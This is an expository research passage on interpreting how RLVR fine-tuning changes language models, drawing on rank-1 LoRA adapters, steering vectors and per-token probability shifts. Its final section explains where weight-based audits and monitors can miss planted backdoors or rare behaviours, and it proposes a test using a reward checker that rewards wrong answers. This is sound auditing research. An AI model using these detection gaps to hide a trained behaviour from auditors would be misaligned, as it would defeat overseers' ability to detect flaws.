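Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, made the weight change easier to study by restricting it to rank 1 from the start. They trained a LoRA adapter on each of the seven matrices in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each token, every adapter computes one number measuring how closely the matrix's input matches the adapter's input direction. An auditor can therefore follow the whole update through 448 numbers per token.

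The adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The researchers also switched off parts of it:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| Rank-1 LoRA | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Without its attention adapters | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| Without its feed-forward adapters | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.0% | 92.2% | 59.1% |

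Removing the feed-forward adapters had the largest effect, eliminating most of the gain on all three tests. Removing a single adapter changed the output probabilities most when it was in a middle or late layer, especially layers 44 to 46 and 62. On AIME, the base, rank-1 and fully trained models answered 7, 15 and 18 of 30 questions correctly, so one more correct answer from the rank-1 model would raise the share of the gain it recovers by about nine percentage points.

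To interpret the adapters, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that activated each one most strongly and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. One adapter responded to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to position numbers in the names of molecules. The language model classified 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. The adapters responded more often than neurons to mathematical symbols, solutions and the language of reasoning.

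The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds the 448 numbers from a larger set of features but uses only 16 features at a time. About 2,000 features remained in use, and the language model judged 62% of those to have one clear meaning. The improvement suggests many meanings are each spread over several adapters. If so, a single component may be the wrong unit for an auditor to read.

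These labels describe when an adapter is active, not how it affects the answer. A direct test of that effect was inconclusive. Adding an adapter's direction to the activations had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times its normal strength, and at that strength the model tended to keep writing "Wait" and backtracking.

The adapter was also trained with SFT, on 1,000 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, rather than with RLVR. It is evidence of what a low-rank reasoning adapter can look like, but RLVR may change different things. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tested nine pairs of base and thinking models. Adding vectors to the base model recovered most of the gap between the two when the thinking model was trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it was trained with SFT on another model's answers. SFT may therefore have taught the adapter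 behaviours that the base model lacked.

### Directions that did come from RLVR

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used RLVR to train vectors added to a frozen model's activations. These vectors are easier to interpret than components of ΔW because what they add to the activations doesn't depend on the input.

In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector in the last layer produced over half of the gain from full training. Its main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". Putting "To" at the start of each answer, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points. That is about three quarters of the vector's gain, and more than a third of the full gain from RLVR. This experiment is close to the control missing from Cai and colleagues' test of opening tokens, and it suggests that some of the gain doesn't depend on understanding the particular problem.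 In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and produced much less of the gain.

An auditor can thus find a direction that explains a large part of a benchmark score and still learn little about how the model reasons. Knowing that a vector makes "To" more likely does not explain why answers that start with "To" are more often right.

There may also be more than one direction that works. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* trained fixed vectors to imitate RLVR-trained models. On most tasks, one vector per layer recovered over 85% of the gain. The researchers then trained more sets, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On a science test, the first set scored 67.5% and the eighth scored 62.0%. Sinii and colleagues found less redundancy in mathematics, where perpendicular vectors in two middle layers performed worse than the originals.

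The vectors in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* were broadly similar whether the imitated model had gone through full training or LoRA. Across six pairs of science topics, skill transferred more between topics whose vectors were more similar. An auditor may therefore find that RLVR runs agree more in their activations than in their weights, where the changes can be nearly orthogonal.

### Changes in token probabilities

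The same update also changes the probabilities of tokens. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, compare the two models on each token y:

Δlog p(y) = log p_RLVR(y) − log p_base(y)

If a token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.10, its Δlog p is −1.39. Here "direction" means whether a token became more or less likely, not a singular direction of a matrix.

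The researchers had the base model write answers to AIME 2024 problems. Whenever it chose a token whose Δlog p was below a cutoff, they replaced that token with one from the RLVR model. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the RLVR model's accuracy. Selecting tokens by the size of Δlog p, ignoring its sign, required more replacements. All the trained models in these comparisons had gone through RLVR, so this is more direct evidence about RLVR than the backdoor studies provide.

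The low percentage is to be expected when two models agree on most tokens. A standard sampling rule can turn samples from one model into exact samples from the other by rejecting and replacing some tokens, and the share it replaces equals the average difference between the models' distributions. The useful information for an auditor is which tokens are replaced.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also reports the reverse test, in which putting a similarly small share of the base model's token choices into the RLVR model's answers lowered accuracy to the base level, and sometimes below it. These token choices are therefore sufficient and necessary for the gain in the models tested.

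Huang and colleagues attribute the concentration to unlikely tokens producing larger gradients than likely ones. For a token with probability p, the total absolute size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is proportional to 2(1 − p). This factor is 0.02 for a token with 99% probability and 1.8 for one with 10%. When the researchers excluded the least likely tokens from the answers generated during training, the model improved much less.

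Adjusting 5.2% of a 32-billion-weight DAPO model's tokens slightly further in the direction that training had moved them raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.5% to 55.3%. Adjusting 20% of tokens gave no further benefit.

This method identifies the decisions that training changed, but not the weights responsible. It also covers only the prompts the auditor tries. Comparing weights could in principle reveal a behaviour that no test prompt triggers, so the two methods complement each other.

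### What a weight audit can miss

An auditor of an RLVR run needs the checkpoint from just before that run, which developers may not release. If the only earlier weights predate SFT, ΔW will include both stages, and its leading components will probably reflect SFT, which usually changes weights far more. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their monitor without base weights, applying SVD to the trained matrices, and detection ranged from perfect to nearly random depending on the model. An auditor could also use the wrong base model without noticing. Altaf did so by accident, and the spectrum looked normal.

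Even with the right checkpoint, an auditor may not find the behaviour that matters in the leading components. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors using 20% to 50% of the training examples, and warn that a rarer behaviour could fall outside the top directions. In RLVR, most of the energy of ΔW can lie outside the leading component, and removing the rest can change safety scores. An auditor who checks only whether the leading component restores mathematical accuracy could therefore miss a flaw elsewhere in ΔW.

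A direct test would start two RLVR runs from the same model, one with a correct checker and one with a checker that also rewards a known type of wrong answer. Auditors who did not know which run had the faulty checker could examine the leading components, the remaining components and the changed token probabilities separately. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether any warning sign comes from the faulty reward or from ordinary variation between runs.
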